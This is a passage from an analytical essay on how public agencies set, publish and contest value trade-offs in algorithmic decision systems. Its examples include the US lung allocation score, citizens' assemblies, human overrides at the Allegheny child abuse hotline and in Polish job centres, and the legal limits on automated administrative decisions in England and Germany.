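Sunstein later supported openness, arguing in 2018 with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan that algorithms must be specified precisely, which brings trade-offs between values into view. They were writing about discrimination, where someone who suspects an official of bias can only ask for reasons, which the official may hide or not know, but an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr similarly argued that regulators would have to quantify value judgements they now make in general terms. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* treats a well-defined objective as a precondition for using the technology.

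These arguments are right about what a designer has to write down, but other people may never see it. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) cites an investigation by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 American states for information about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm and the details of its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software should solve or how to measure its success. In Wisconsin, a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, and took the case to the state's supreme court. The courts still could not establish how the program used gender, which the vendor had apparently decided.

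Publishing an aim does not guarantee that people will notice its drawbacks. Ministers announced their aim for England's 2020 exam grades months ahead, but few people saw how it would harm individual students until the results arrived. Openness helps most when an agency shows what would happen to identifiable people under each choice, early enough to change the decision.

Many people distrust the police or the welfare office, and Coyle also thinks it naïve to expect a published objective to resolve their conflicts with these agencies. She argues that governments should first make their institutions trustworthy. This is sound advice, but an agency is unlikely to earn trust while it conceals what its software is for.

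### Living with a published measure

Openness may also change what people care about. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people and groups with rich, subtle values who encounter a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and let it take over their reasoning. American law schools once had different missions, such as legal research, corporate practice or service to poor communities. After the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank them, many applicants stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school. Governments likewise pursued higher rankings in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which scores countries on quality of life, although no concrete reward depended on the rankings and the index's makers warned at length that the score was a gross simplification.

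Nguyen accepts some simple measures. Someone who counts steps to get fit, and asks after a few months whether the counting has helped, still decides whether to keep using the number. He also thinks a shared number can be worth its drawbacks when many people have to coordinate, as they do in cutting carbon emissions. An agency can therefore use a published score safely if somebody regularly compares it with the purposes behind it and has the power to drop it. Without these safeguards, staff who once had to think about both speed and care may come to think only about the formula that combines them.

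Thoma, in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, objects to a single official measure even if citizens have chosen it democratically. Her main example is inflation. The UK's headline index weights each household by its spending. In a country of two households, one might spend £900 a week and the other £100. If their costs rose by 2% and 10% respectively, this method would put inflation at 2.8%, while counting the households equally would put it at 6%. A parliament could legitimately choose either method. But if it chose the first and published nothing else, campaigners for poor households would have to argue from anecdotes while their opponents quoted official statistics. That would make it harder for the campaigners to hold the government to account or to win the next argument about the method.

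Thoma's two proposed remedies are dashboards that show several measures side by side and tools that let anyone adjust the weights. Neither makes the decision, and she accepts that policymakers must eventually weigh everything together. An office with one home to allocate must choose one household even when different measures favour different households. It can still use one formula to decide and publish how other formulas would have ranked the same households.

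Stating values in words has its own risks. In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues draw on ethnographic research, based on observing people at work, from five European countries. They find that appeals to public values can produce the opposite of what people intended when the values become disconnected from local circumstances, from the people who have to put them into practice, or from other values. One of the five problems they list is "value narrowing", and the exam regulator's use of "fairness" to mean mainly a common standard for every school seems a good example. Scharlach replies in *Finding the value of values* that many other kinds of values are just as hard to define precisely, so agencies would not solve the problem by choosing different words.

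### How American lungs got their weights

The United States has made an unusually well-documented attempt to set weights in public. Until 2023, a computer sorted people waiting for a lung transplant into 36 classes and ranked them only within each class. A candidate 249 nautical miles from the donor could therefore come before a much sicker one 251 nautical miles away. A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs, proposed replacing the classes with one score out of 100. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the committee set the weights in that score.

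Nobody had previously examined what weights the old rules implied. To estimate them, analysts first looked for the points system that came closest to reproducing the old rankings. For adult donors, proximity made up 81% of that score, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

Next, the committee invited patients, professionals and the public to compare goals two at a time, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. In the standard version, people say how many times more important one goal is than another. Suppose someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant and six times as much as distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance. These answers are consistent and give weights of 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for distance. If the same person had said that urgency matters only three times as much as distance,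 the answers would conflict, because the other two imply that it matters six times as much. The method would then give compromise weights of about 53%, 33% and 14%.

As a group, the 196 participants favoured children, survival before and after the transplant, and candidates whose biology makes them hard to match with a donor. Efficiency ranked low, except among respondents from organ procurement organisations. The gap between these answers and the 81% for proximity is good evidence for Kleinberg's side of the argument. The old rules had let distance dominate, which this group did not want, and it took a numerical model to show this.

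The respondents' answers did not determine the weights. Miller and Alcorn put the respondents' weight on hard-to-match biology at about 40%, but it was 17% in the scenarios they call closest to the respondents' preferences, and the committee adopted 15%. Simulations had a large influence. In the two simulations below, efficiency makes up 10% of the score.

| Simulated result | Old rules | Urgency and later survival weighted equally | Urgency weighted twice as much |
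|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 |
| Recipients who die within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.7% |
| Median distance from donor, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 345 |

By choosing equal weights, the committee accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list than it had to, in return for better survival after transplants. Some of that benefit would come after the two years covered by the table. People can reasonably disagree with that choice, but under the old rules they would not have known that anyone had made one.

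The network also put a tool online that let anyone change the weights and see how the order of sample patients changed, much as Thoma recommends.

### Two patients, one pair of lungs

The system rates each candidate from 0 to 100 on every goal, multiplies each rating by the goal's weight, and adds up the results to get a score. The table gives the original weights, the revised weights that now apply, and invented ratings for two adults, P and Q. P is sicker and Q is nearer to the donor.

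| Goal | Original weight | Revised weight | P's rating | Q's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% | 23.6% | 80 | 60 |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% | 60 | 64 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 15% | 14.2% | 20 | 10 |
| Under 18 | 20% | 18.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Past organ donor | 5% | 4.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Efficient placement | 10% | 15% | 30 | 80 |
| **Total, original weights** | | | **41.0** | 40.5 |
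| **Total, revised weights** | | | 40.4 | **42.7** |

With the original weights, P gets 20 points for urgency, 15 for survival, 3 for biology and 3 for efficiency, and receives the lung offer. Under the revised weights, Q receives it. The revision moved only five percentage points into efficiency, but one rating point of urgency now counts for about 1.6 points of efficiency, down from 2.5.

Under the same weights, being under 18 counts as much as 80 rating points of urgency, and having once donated an organ counts as much as 20.

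The ratings contain value judgements too. The committee used a straight line for survival after a transplant, reasoning that every extra day of life is equally useful. For urgency it used a curve that rises steeply as death approaches, because losing one day matters more to someone who can wait four days than to someone who can wait 100. It also chose a steep curve for biological obstacles, so that most of the points go to the people who are hardest to match. Miller and Alcorn say that using a single curve for blood type, antibodies and height turns an ethical discussion into one about objective medical criteria. But while the share of donors a patient can accept is a medical fact, how steeply the points should rise as that share falls is a value judgement.

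### What happened next

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023, according to the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants, fewer deaths on the waiting list and no decline in short-term survival after surgery. Women and short people appear to have better access than before. The weights may not account for all of these improvements, since the supply of donated organs and the technology for preserving them were changing at the same time.

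In a public comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution of the network, writes that transplants for people with blood type O fell after the change. The old rules had protected these patients by favouring candidates whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and the simulations had underestimated how much this mattered. People with type O can accept about half of all donors, which earned them less than half of the five blood type points on the committee's steep curve. The network raised their points in September 2023, and Sinha says their transplant rate improved.

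In October 2025, HRSA reported that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order, a rise that correlated with the new score. The network's board responded with an emergency change that raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. Commenters date the vote to 20 November 2025. HRSA expects the change to shorten journeys and simplify logistics, but acknowledges that it will not entirely stop lungs from going out of order.

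Several commenters say that the network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that the board had not consulted the public first. An anonymous transplant physician writes that out-of-order allocation had already fallen back to its earlier level. In the 2021 simulations, with urgency and later survival weighted equally, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% cut the median distance by 70 nautical miles and added nine deaths on the waiting list. These figures are only a guide to the effects of the board's change, because the other weights in the simulation differed slightly from the ones the board adopted.

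Valapour et al. praise the score's modular design because its weights can change to reflect "a contemporary and collective ethos" among people who work in lung transplantation. The emergency vote overruled those people by changing the weights. Still, because the weights were public, patients and surgeons could say exactly what had changed and what they thought they would lose.

### Asking about results instead of patients

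The lung exercise asked people to compare the ingredients of a score. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that such questions confuse means with ends. They instead asked people to compare results for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants, travel and equity. A computer then searched for the policy that would best deliver the results people wanted.

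The method treats each person's view as a weighted sum and narrows down the weights with every answer. Suppose there are two aims, each scored from 0 to 1. Someone who prefers a system that scores (0.8, 0.6) to one that scores (0.6, 0.8) must give the first aim more than half the weight. If the same person also prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (0.96, 0.28), the first aim must have less than two-thirds of the weight. The study had more than two aims, and participants answered about 40 questions each.

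Judged by the participants' combined weights, the current American policy for allocating hearts achieves 66% of what would be possible with perfect hindsight, and the computer's policy achieves 95%. These percentages show that the computer's policy serves the weights the researchers gave it well, but they would be just as high if those weights were badly chosen. The new policy also beat the current one on nearly every separate aim, which is more persuasive because it gives people with quite different weights reason to prefer the new policy.

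Zilberstein and colleagues assume a weighted sum partly for practical reasons. They prove that if people's preferences could take any form in which more of each aim is never worse, the information needed to find the best policy could grow exponentially with the number of aims. They also tested whether language models given the participants' written explanations could predict answers better than the weights did. None could, which supports the assumption for these participants. But a weighted sum cannot represent someone who cares above all about balance, like the people who would choose the middle procedure for benefit appeals.

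Sunstein thinks people often find it easier to agree about particular cases than about general aims, which raises a different worry. Someone might approve of a mix of results but object to how the resulting policy ranks two actual patients. Researchers could test for this by showing participants both the mix of results and the ranking. If the participants' answers conflict, it is not obvious which ones an agency should follow.

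### Thirty thousand advisers and ninety-nine citizens

Larger groups have also worked through public trade-offs. In spring 2020, researchers at Delft University of Technology asked the Dutch public which coronavirus restrictions the government should relax first. They used participatory value evaluation, a method that asks people to choose as if they were a minister who cannot do everything at once. About 30,000 people chose among eight options after seeing each option's estimated effects, including the extra pressure on hospitals.

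From these choices the researchers inferred how much weight participants gave each effect. Participants treated 100 deaths among people under 70 as equivalent to 168 deaths among older people, a ratio that few ministers would want to state publicly. They widely supported reopening businesses such as hairdressers. They disliked exemptions for particular groups because they wanted the rules to unite people. This last view is about the character of a policy more than its measured effects, so a list of weights for deaths and hospital beds would not have included it. The government received the results as advice, so the exercise is better evidence that large numbers of people can make such choices than that governments will act on them.

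Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had a clearer effect with far fewer people. It was a mini-public, a small group that organisers select at random to resemble the population. Its 99 members spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering the constitutional ban on abortion, with evidence from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. In the final ballots, 64% voted to allow abortion without restricting the reasons for it. A parliamentary committee took up the proposals, and voters removed the ban in a referendum in May 2018, with 66.4% in favour. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

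The assembly's members voted on a rule that a majority could support for different reasons. They did not have to settle when life begins or how much a woman's freedom should count against it. A mini-public that had to assign percentages to life and liberty might well have failed. For some public software, such as a program that checks eligibility, designers need only a rule of this kind. For a system that ranks people for scarce help, they would need more than such a rule from the citizens.

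Either group could also have recommended leaving things as they were. Amsterdam's council of benefit claimants made that its main request, but the city went ahead with its trial. A panel that can adjust a system's weights but cannot reject the system has no say in the harder decision of whether to use it at all.

### Settings that people can see and dispute

Citizens cannot debate every setting in every system, so Mulligan and Bamberger want to build some of the deliberation into the software. Under what they call contestable design, a system should show its users the settings that involve value judgements, prompt staff to keep thinking instead of deferring to its output, and let people challenge its reasoning while they use it.

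One of their examples is HunchLab, a program that predicts where crimes will happen so that police can decide where to patrol. It lets each community decide how serious one crime is compared with another. Suppose the program expects 0.02 murders and one burglary a week in the north of a city, and no murders and two burglaries in the south. If a murder counts as much as 20 burglaries, the north scores 1.4 and the south scores 2, so the patrol goes south. If a murder counts as much as 100 burglaries, the north scores 3 and the patrol goes north. The two areas score the same when a murder counts as much as 50 burglaries. A resident who knows nothing about statistics can follow this reasoning and object to it.

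Mulligan and Bamberger also want staff to be able to change consequential settings easily, such as how confident a face-recognition system must be before it reports a match. They distrust defaults because users tend to leave them alone. But this risks two offices treating the same person differently, because one manager worries more about missed cases and another about false alarms. The questions of who can see a setting and who can change it need separate answers. For example, everyone affected could see the confidence threshold, while only an elected council could change it.

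In their later *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) similarly recommend modest designs that keep options open wherever possible instead of fixing values in place. They also want the public to take part throughout a system's life. A consultation before launch will miss problems that appear only in use, such as the fall in transplants for people with type O blood.

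### Whose weights, and for how long?

Participants in these exercises are seldom a fair sample. The 196 respondents to the lung exercise heard about it mainly through transplant organisations and patient groups, so someone whose doctor never mentioned a transplant probably would not have known about the exercise. Random selection reduces the problem, but some people decline the invitation, and a group of 99 citizens will include few members of any small minority. People who depend heavily on a decision may also deserve more of a say than a random sample would give them.

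Answers also depend on how organisers put the question. After the lung exercise, the committee changed its measure of post-transplant survival from one year to five. About 90% of recipients survive the first year, so nearly everyone would have scored the same on the old measure, and even a large weight on it would have changed few rankings. The same weight on five-year survival separates many more candidates. Two doctors at a Florida hospital say this puts older people with scarred lungs at a disadvantage, because they tend not to live as long after surgery. Respondents who favoured "post-transplant survival" had not necessarily agreed to that. Organisers can reduce such surprises by showing people how their answers would affect sample patients and letting them reconsider.

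Averaging people's weights can also produce a choice that most of them would reject. Suppose three people give urgency 45%, 45% and 90% of the weight, and give the rest to efficiency. The average for urgency is 60%. If one patient leads by ten points on urgency and another leads by ten on efficiency, the averaged formula ranks the more urgent patient first, although two of the three people would choose the other. Averaging weights avoids the impossibility result in Arrow's theorem, but only by assuming that a percentage point means the same to everyone. In the lung exercise, an average would also have hidden the disagreement between procurement staff and everybody else, which resurfaced five years later when the board raised the weight on efficiency. An agency that published each group's weights separately would at least know where to expect disagreement.

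Finally, the weights may outlast the agreement behind them. In *AI public value creation*, Cordella and Gualdi (2026) studied SISFOH, the system Peru uses to decide which households qualify for welfare. They describe a "lock-in", in which definitions of value that happened to prevail at one time are built into technical systems and become hard to revise democratically. Officials come to treat the classifications as objective and lose the discretion that once let them adapt.

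The lung score had nearly the opposite problem, since a board could change it by emergency vote before the public could comment. Agencies need a procedure that makes revision routine without making it easy for current officials to change the formula at will. According to Sinha, the emergency change includes a clause that makes it expire after twelve months, and this clause triggered the public consultation. Ordinary weights could also have an expiry date, so that an agency would have to defend its formula every few years even if nobody had complained.

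## Does a human power to override supply the missing judgement?

The public can set the weights in a lung allocation score through deliberation, but they cannot anticipate every patient. As a simpler safeguard, many agencies let an official reject the system's answer. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that people should remain involved as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in unusual cases, especially in welfare and social housing.

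An official might override a system for any of three reasons. Suppose software ranks a woman 40th for a council flat. Her caseworker might find that the software recorded her monthly income as weekly, and correct the error. The caseworker might know that she has just left a violent partner, which the form has no field for. Or the data might be correct and complete, but the caseworker might still think the formula gives safety too little weight.

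The last case is the only one in which the caseworker supplies a value judgement that the objective left out. It is also the hardest kind of override to study. Researchers can check a corrected income against a payslip, but they have no similar way to check whether a caseworker gave safety the right weight.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups that could apply for different kinds of help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a score built from 24 facts, eight collected at registration and the rest in an interview at a computer. Clerks had to match each answer to an item on a list, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. About two-thirds of people went into a middle group that received most of the help. Nearly a third, including many with a disability, chronic illness or addiction, went into a group that job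 centres offered very little.

Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but according to early statistics they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most didn't have time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. An article from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

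The clerks' employers did not think the software was nearly always right, although a rate this low could mean that it was. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The rate may also understate how much judgement clerks used. A clerk who wanted to help someone could pick a different obstacle from the list of 22 before the computer produced a score, and the case would then be counted as agreement.

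In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) used several research methods to study how Polish staff oversaw the system. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to trust computers too much, but she found that policy, office organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also shaped what staff did. If so, training in thinking critically about algorithms would not have helped a clerk who had no time to read the file.

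### Do people trust machines too much?

Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) traces the idea to studies of cockpit crews, who relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes a medical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, their accuracy fell significantly on the scans where the suggestion was wrong. Experienced radiologists were also susceptible.

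The EDPS also sees automation bias in Durham, England, where police officers often followed a tool that predicted reoffending. This is weaker evidence, because officers would also often agree with a good tool. To find bias, researchers need cases where the advice is wrong and the person could have known it.

In two experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 1,509 participants made simulated decisions about the employment of Dutch schoolteachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, although they may have trusted both too much.

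The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", following advice when it fits what one already believes. Participants followed the prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern in a later experiment with civil servants. They suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

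These experiments all test whether people notice when advice conflicts with the evidence, not whether they can repair a poor trade-off between values. Selective adherence is still a concern for every kind of override, because an official who often rejects advice may do so mainly when it favours people he distrusts.

### Hotline workers who caught faulty scores

The best field evidence on overrides comes from Allegheny County's child abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The county's Family Screening Tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of entering foster care scores 18 or more, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

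After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault gave it some wrong inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals in which staff had a real choice.

| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
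| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, other calls | About 30% |

Staff clearly relied on more than the score on the screen. When the tool showed a middling score that should have been higher, they investigated about twice as often as for other calls with similar scores. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range. However, the recalculated scores could include facts that emerged after the call, such as who was responsible for the harm, which would make the staff look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later facts had less effect than the fault.

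Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When scores were too high, they investigated noticeably fewer calls only in the top range. The data fit two explanations. Staff may have found it easier to see signs of danger than signs of safety. They may also have thought it worse to miss a child in danger than to make a needless visit, in which case a value judgement affected how they corrected errors.

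The table also suggests that most overrides were unrelated to the fault. Staff dropped 34% of all calls labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled by mistake. Mistaken labels would have to make up about 40% of the total to account for half of the overrides, but the displayed scores were usually right or nearly right. Staff probably based most of their overrides on something the score did not measure, such as what the caller said or a recent visit to the family. The study cannot show whether those overrides were wise.

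Correcting individual scores did not repair the tool either. Staff made up for many bad scores, apparently without realising that the scores had a common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

### Time, information, authority and blame

The hotline staff had several advantages over the Polish clerks. They could listen to the caller and consult the county's own records, which still contained the correct information. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also had the authority to disagree, and although they needed a supervisor's approval, they still dropped a third of the mandatory calls. Polish clerks could override without approval but expected blame if the decision went wrong. Since the two systems differed in many other ways, the comparison cannot show which advantage mattered most.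 It also does not show whether new staff, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

How much time an official needs depends on the task. Nineteen seconds may be enough to check the labels on a short consultation reply, but it would not be enough to read a family's file. Officials also need to know which files to read. The EDPS warns that a system may not pass an unusual case to a person unless its designers have made it do so. A benefits system could, for example, alert an official when someone's declared income conflicts with the records, but it would not alert them to a hardship that nobody has recorded.

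Showing officials more information does not always help. The EDPS recommends telling them how confident the system is and why it reached its answer. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a neat summary might have discouraged hotline staff from looking at the original records, which had the correct figures.

A human reviewer's authority has to include the power to change the result. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group on England's 2020 exam grades could not change how Ofqual applied its model. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) reports that, for similar reasons, an Austrian court considered training, routine scrutiny, record-keeping and independent review when it asked whether people were really involved in a decision.

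Even when all these conditions are met, overrides can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones but also overturn 10% of the right ones. They correct 80 mistakes and introduce 990, leaving 1,010 instead of 100. If 2,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 1,600 and introduce 800, reducing the total to 1,200. At these rates, review reduces the number of mistakes only if more than one recommendation in nine is wrong.

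An agency with an accurate system should therefore be cautious about asking staff to second-guess every result. But this calculation counts only errors and leaves out overrides that correct a poor trade-off between values.

### Exceptions as a limited budget

Officials who are free to make exceptions cannot make one for everybody. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this limit as a budget in *Budgeting Discretion*. By default, each available place goes to the neediest household. A caseworker can instead give the place to a household that would gain more from it, but only a limited number of times.

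Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two days. Each day there is a 50% chance that the neediest household would also gain most, so that overriding would achieve nothing. Otherwise, an override would add 2 or 10 points of welfare, with equal probability. An override saved for tomorrow is worth 3 points on average, so the caseworker should use it today for a gain of 10 but not for 2. If the possible gains were 5 and 7, a saved override would still be worth 3 points on average, but the caseworker should use it at the first opportunity because both gains are greater than 3.

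Doubling all the gains would also double the value of waiting, so the caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the rate at which an ideal caseworker overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. It makes sense to save overrides for the most important cases if a few matter far more than the rest, and to use them early if most exceptions are worth about the same.

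The researchers compared the model with homelessness placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgement. There was no algorithm to override, so they fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and counted each departure from its predictions as an override. The odds of a departure were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. For example, if caseworkers departed from the predictions in 20% of placements from Tuesday to Friday, they would do so in about 24% of Monday placements. Departures were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months. In December the odds were 41% lower than in October.

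The availability of places also affected caseworkers' decisions. They sometimes sent a household to an emergency shelter when the usual choice would have been transitional housing, which is scarcer. The odds of their doing so fell by about 19% for every four or five extra households that had left transitional housing in the previous week.

The data do not show that caseworkers start each week with fresh judgement and have less of it by Friday. A busy Monday would not by itself raise the share of placements that depart from the pattern, but households that had waited all weekend might be in worse condition and need more exceptions. Pokharel and colleagues cannot separate these explanations and treat the calendar results only as descriptive. Some "overrides" may also have been routine decisions based on facts missing from the tree.

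Still, a household's chance of an exception varied with when it arrived and how many places were free. Free places are a good reason to be more generous, but the day of the week is a good reason only if households that arrived on Mondays had different needs. An agency that relies on overrides could check its own records for such patterns.

This model comes closer than the experiments to representing the missing value judgement, because the default prioritises need and caseworkers override it to increase total benefit. But the model assumes that caseworkers want to maximise total benefit. The St. Louis records do not measure how much each household would have gained, so we cannot tell from them whether caseworkers made exceptions for that reason.

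### Whose values does the official apply?

Governments often automate decisions because they distrust officials' discretion. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that critics of Poland's earlier system said it was opaque and inconsistent between regions, and that it favoured unemployed people with better skills. Letting officials override an algorithm can bring these problems back. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to see risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff did not follow the tool more readily for one racial group than another in a way that would have added to existing disparities.

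The EDPS quotes a warning by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that in a badly designed combination of humans and algorithms, "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed, human bias undermines algorithmic consistency". Lord Sales defends human discretion but also thinks courts should recognise the value of applying a policy consistently, as long as officials can make exceptions for unusual cases.

Unbiased officials may also undo a choice that elected politicians had the right to make. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who choose a system's goals from those who decide individual cases. They prove that a policymaker who ignores how staff will use their overrides can choose the wrong algorithm, even if staff are allowed to change only a small share of its recommendations.

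Overriding even a small share of a system's recommendations can change its results considerably. Suppose an employment service has 100 training places for 1,000 jobseekers, and a minister has chosen a system that gives half the places to women. Staff may change at most 2% of the 1,000 recommendations, or 20. If they withdraw places from ten women and give them to ten men, the number of women in training falls from 50 to 40.

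Staff might do this without knowing that they were defeating the minister's aim. Each might see one man who seemed a little more likely to find work after training, without seeing the totals. Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that staff need to know what the policymaker is trying to achieve. An agency that lets staff override a system therefore still has to state the system's aims. If it tells staff only to use their judgement, each official has to decide how to rank the aims, as the Dutch student grants officers did.

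Officials could still work out a good ranking gradually, but they would have to record why they overrode the system, and someone would have to compare those reasons across offices. If many caseworkers overrode a housing score because it did not account for domestic violence, the agency could add that information to the form. If caseworkers disagreed about how much domestic violence should count, that would be a question for the agency's elected leaders. Recording reasons would have to be easy, though, or it would discourage overrides, as SweetREX's requirement for written explanations may have discouraged reviewers from saving a regulation.

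### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do what the policies ask of them, when the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argues that such policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, which lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm.

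The Allegheny results are evidence against a sweeping version of the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not against Green's point about legitimacy. Amsterdam's council of benefit claimants, for instance, wanted no scoring at all, so a promise that an investigator would look at each flagged file would not have satisfied it.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it and produce evidence that any human oversight they promise will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency could easily collect some of this evidence by adding known mistakes to a trial and counting how many its staff caught in the time they would normally have. Such a trial could not show that staff would balance need and benefit correctly, so the agency would have to defend that balance in the public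 review.

### The duty to ask about the machine

English law already requires public authorities to inform themselves before they decide. The leading case, *Tameside*, reached the House of Lords in 1976. The education secretary had approved a council's plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. It had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan.

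*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had to decide whether it was unreasonable for the council to proceed, which is different from whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

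Huq argues that an authority using AI has a similar duty to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as to check the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out. This duty matters because the UK's statutory safeguards for automated decisions do not apply where an official is meaningfully involved. For example, a council may be legally required to house people in urgent need but use software that predicts which applicants will cost public services the most. Officials who asked whether the software was suitable would find that even an accurate prediction of cost does not establish whether an applicant's need is urgent.

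The duty to inquire has limits. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that authorities mainly decide for themselves how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test is flexible enough, because information about a system can become essential to a rational decision when an authority relies heavily on that system. This is an argument about how courts should extend *Tameside*, and a department could reasonably dispute how much testing the case requires.

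A caseworker with 30 files to finish cannot investigate a machine learning model. The authority could do most of the investigation once and give its staff the results. Lord Sales suggests that courts should ask whether the official considered how the system performs in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how uncertain the connection between those inputs and the prediction is. He suggests they also ask how much weight the official gave to factors outside the algorithm.

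The Court of Appeal has said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. The duty to inquire is therefore most demanding where a statute leaves the most to judgement. But knowing how accurate a system is does not settle whether a home should go to the household in greater need or to the one it would help more.

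## Which decisions does the law keep from automation?

An official who can override a system may have no time or reason to do so. A legislature can go further and require a person to make the decision. As early as 1978, France's data protection law barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Modern laws cover far more than courts, and they restrict automation according to how much discretion a decision involves, its effect on the person, the technology used, or the level of risk.

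### Discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). In German law, an agency has discretion when a statute says it "may" act, leaving it to choose whether and how. It has a margin of assessment in the few areas where courts largely leave it to judge whether a legal condition is met, such as the marking of an oral exam.

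Legislators have allowed agencies to automate some routine work. A rule on broadcasting fees, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically, but only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, contained the same condition and a duty to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss. For example, the agency would have to consider a letter reporting a death in the household even if the form had no box for it.

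Most German social benefits fall under the social code rather than Section 35a. The code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case. This is more flexible than Section 35a, but someone has to design the software to recognise such a reason.

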